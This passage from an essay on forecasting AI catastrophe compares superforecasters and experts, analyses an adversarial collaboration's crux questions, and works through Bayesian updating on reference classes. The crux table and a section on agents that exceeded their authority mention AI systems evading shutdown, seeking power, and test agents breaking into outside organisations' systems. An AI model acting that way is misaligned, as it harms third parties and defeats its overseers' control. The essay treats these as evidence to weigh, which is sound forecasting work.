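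On climate technology, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. The experts had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters had expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.60 million among experts and 0.32 million among superforecasters. Both groups were too optimistic, so a forecaster who had concluded from the AI results that people underestimate new technologies would have made the climate forecasts worse. The AI and climate experts were different people, but the results are still a reason not to treat "technology" as a single class, even when judging forecasters.

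Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the existing trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't occur. Still, each rule was fixed in advance, so forecasters couldn't adjust it.

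### From test scores to extinction

Larsen counted the superforecasters' poor record on AI tests against their opinions about AI risk, but the tournament data give him only limited support. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so nobody can use general forecasting skill, as measured so far, to pick the right estimate. That comparison used accuracy on every subject, so it doesn't rule out a link between accuracy on AI in particular and views about extinction.

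An error about capabilities mainly affects the estimate for the first step towards extinction, building a very powerful system, and has much less effect on the estimates for loss of control and the deaths that might follow. In Rosenberg and colleagues' follow-up study, the median sceptic put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at 90%, slightly above the median worried participant's 88%. Raising that 90% to 100% would multiply the sceptic's estimate of catastrophe by only 1/0.9, from 0.12% to about 0.13%. Nearly all of the gap between the two groups' estimates of catastrophe comes from the later steps, which test scores don't measure.

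Evidence about timing could still matter. The same sceptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in about 2450, while the worried group expected this in 2045. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. If AI is moving faster than the sceptics expected, some of the danger they placed in later centuries may belong in this one. But that depends on whether a faster start also brings the dangerous stage forward, which benchmark scores can't show.

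In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe extinction as a subject with slow feedback on accuracy and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". A good proxy would be a near-term event whose probability depends on whether catastrophe lies ahead. The follow-up study tried to find such events.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely and 11 who thought it a serious possibility. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the worried participants were specialists. For eight weeks they considered whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They read, argued on a forum and held moderated video calls in which each had to summarise the other's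 view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31.

The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of even this small convergence came from the debate. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates cited how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI. Another of the six cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose, so at least one participant changed their estimate because of a base rate.

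Each side could state the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues traced part of it to the sceptics' assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinctions that followed the arrival of a more intelligent species. These are more or less the two reference classes in dispute, and people didn't move from one to the other after eight weeks of argument.

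The participants then looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. These are the median answers for five cruxes. The ratio is the worried group's probability of the event divided by the sceptics'.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, worried group | Chance, sceptics | Ratio if it happens | Worried group's risk if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk if yes / if no |
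|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25 | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| A developer disables a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 6 | 30% / 18% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 2.5 | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical way to give AI the goals its makers intend | 5% | 5% | 1 | 2% / 24% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
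| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

An event can show which group forecasts better without changing either group's view of catastrophe. Fast economic growth would favour the worried group's forecasts by 2.5 to 1, but neither group's median estimate of catastrophe would change. The sceptics thought AI was more likely to solve novel mathematical problems than the worried group did. Both groups gave the theoretical solution the same chance, so it can't show who forecasts better, but it would cut the worried group's estimate of catastrophe to 2%.

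Whether evaluators would make this finding was one of the best questions for bringing the groups together, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow a typical disagreement of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points on average. The most likely answer, that evaluators find nothing of the kind, would change little.

It could matter much more to someone outside both groups. Suppose an observer gives the sceptics' view a class weight of 80% and the worried group's view 20%, which puts the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. If evaluators announce the finding, the observer multiplies each weight by the probability that group had given it:

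new weight on the worried group = (0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 86%

The observer's estimate of catastrophe then rises to about 22%. If 2030 passes without such a finding, the weight drops to 16% and the estimate to just under 4%. The calculation assumes that the group with the better forecast for 2030 also has the better one for 2100, which is the point in dispute about forecasting skill. The Forecasting Research Institute raises the same question on its forum page about the study and leaves it open.

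Commenters there argued about how much the sceptics' firmness proved. One thought that an argument that fails to persuade careful forecasters after many hours is probably weak. Another replied that the organisers had chosen these forecasters because they disagreed, so their continued disagreement is weaker evidence than a random group's would be. The objection is fair, although the larger group of superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who had not been selected for scepticism about AI, hadn't changed their views much either.

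Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics said they would move to 1% if the median superforecaster reached 5%, and the worried group would move to 6% if leading AI safety researchers halved their estimates. Treating trusted colleagues as a source of evidence can be sensible, but if everyone in a group waits for the others, the group will respond slowly to outside evidence.

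### The 2026 panel

By 2026, superforecasters and AI experts had moved closer together on when powerful AI would arrive. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected a system to pass four tests of general ability in 2060, and the median AI expert expected this in 2046. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about a more demanding definition, under which AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median year of 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts, assuming such AI arrives before 2100. The experts gave that assumption an 80% chance.

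The two sets of dates come from different people using different definitions, so comparing them can't measure how far anyone's forecast moved. But if superforecasters now expect powerful AI as early as experts do, a later arrival date can no longer be their reason for estimating a lower risk. The institute also thinks recent test results show that the median expert still substantially underestimates progress, so agreement between the groups gives little reassurance that the shared date is right.

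### American firms' use of AI

The share of American firms reporting that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). At that pace, reaching half of all firms would take almost five more years.

This result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow adoption by organisations. Alexander and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project had expected faster adoption, but they never thought that ordinary firms would set the pace, so a modest rise among those firms is only a mild surprise. If they had given this result a 50% chance and Narayanan and Kapoor had given it 80% (invented figures), the likelihood ratio would be 1.6 in favour of normal technology.

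The ratio has to be invented because neither side said beforehand what share of firms using AI in 2026 would count against its view. Without such a figure, people can also describe the same rise as four percentage points in eight months, which sounds slow, or as an increase of more than a fifth, which sounds fast. Counting firms this way also treats a company that tried AI once the same as one that has reorganised around it, so it misses the change that Narayanan and Kapoor consider most important.

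The ratio is probably close to 1 for extinction. The species comparison doesn't predict how many firms will use AI, and a system inside a single laboratory could be dangerous regardless of how many do.

### Agents that exceeded their authority

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents being tested had taken unauthorised actions, including breaking into outside organisations' computer systems. People who group AI with new species or other capable agents had long predicted that such systems would pursue their tasks in ways their makers didn't intend. Narayanan and Kapoor had also predicted failures, but expected them to appear in minor jobs well before anyone trusted the systems with important ones.

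The likelihood ratio depends on how one describes the event. Both sides would have thought it nearly certain that some agent would someday exceed its instructions, so that description gives a ratio close to 1. A break-in at an outside organisation is more specific and harder to call a minor failure, so it should probably count somewhat in favour of the critics. But the agents were under test and the companies found out, which counts the other way, because this is roughly how Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to learn about such faults.

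In 2023, the sceptics gave a 1% chance to a related finding, that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Breaking into a system doesn't by itself meet that standard, but it makes the standard look easier to meet. The sceptics also told Rosenberg and colleagues that real-world demonstrations would sway them more than theory, so by their own account such incidents should count for more than a record test score.

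Rosenberg and colleagues also noticed that a category can shape the evidence about it. When asked to imagine an AI resisting shutdown, a person who expects dangerous AI may picture a system defying a government, while a sceptic may picture a trivial case that only technically qualifies. Readers can also interpret a real incident differently, with one seeing an early sign of lost control and another seeing a badly configured test. The evidence is circular if each then cites the incident as support for the category that led them to their interpretation.

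Counting incidents over time wouldn't be enough, because companies that run more agents or look harder for misbehaviour will report more of it whichever category is right. The number of serious incidents per million hours of agents' work, under similar monitoring, would be more useful. The critics should expect that rate to rise as systems become more capable, while someone who expects ordinary engineering to keep up should expect it to fall.

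### Procedures against circular evidence

A forecaster can fix the class and its membership rule before looking up the rate, as the British government did for transport projects. For AI, the rule might be "every technology that a fifth of American adults had used within three years of its first mass-market product", with someone else measuring how long each took to raise productivity. This stops forecasters from trying classes until one supports their view, as long as they publish every rule they register. But anyone who has followed the debate already knows that electricity took decades to raise productivity and that no invention has caused human extinction, and can write a rule that includes the cases that suit their view.

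Someone who doesn't know the question can choose the class instead. House appraisers who didn't know the contract price reached lower values, and Green and Armstrong disguised most of their conflicts for a similar reason. A researcher could describe AI to historians without naming it and ask for the closest precedents. But the wording of the description would strongly influence their choice. For example, "a machine that acts without an operator" suggests weapons, and "a tool that firms must retrain their staff to use" suggests electricity. The two sides would have to agree on the wording first, and trying to do so could at least show which features they disagree about.

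An AI forecasting system could match cases to hundreds of differently worded descriptions, which would show how far the wording determines the class. It wouldn't be a blinded appraiser, though, because language models learn from text in which people have already compared AI with electricity and with new species, and a model could easily recognise the subject. Leading questions, like the one the essayist admitted putting to ChatGPT, can also steer it.

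Testing a rule on technologies left out of the sample shows whether it predicts anything. Farmer and Lafond tested cost forecasts this way, forecasting from past dates. The simple rules in the 2022 tournament passed a similar test against human forecasters. An AI system needs a stricter test, because its training data may include how an old technology turned out. It can be tested fairly only on technologies whose results came after that data ended.

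This kind of test has almost no power for extinction, because a rule that always predicts "no" would be right about every past technology. Suppose one rule gives each technology a 0.38% chance of causing extinction and another gives 3%, the medians from the tournament. To favour the lower figure by 20 to 1, we would need about 112 independent technologies that did not cause extinction but posed the kind of danger that people fear from AI, and nobody has such a list. The test is much better suited to questions about cost, adoption or accidents, where both outcomes have occurred many times.

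A forecaster who publishes the result under every plausible class, as Freitas-Groff did, can't hide unfavorable results. But the forecaster still has to decide which classes are plausible, and can pad the list with convenient ones. Letting an opponent add classes would help, although the list would then show the range of the dispute and not where the answer lies within it.

Forecasters can also say in advance what evidence would change their class weights. The 2023 collaboration is the most thorough trial of this, and it shows how much the wording matters. Both groups cared whether AI systems tend to seek resources and avoid shutdown whatever their final goals. But when a question asked for four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this, neither group's median forecast moved. One participant thought such demonstrations were too easy to produce, and another said the forecast depended almost entirely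 on who judged them. Forecasters therefore need to name who will judge the evidence as well as what it would be.

An observer also needs to estimate how far success in forecasting 2030 carries over to 2100. One simple method is to shrink the likelihood ratio by raising it to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0.5, for example, reduces the ratio of 25 for the evaluators' finding to 5, so the weight on the worried group rises from 20% to 56% instead of 86%. No record shows what the power should be, but an observer who writes it down before 2030 can't choose it afterwards to protect an opinion.
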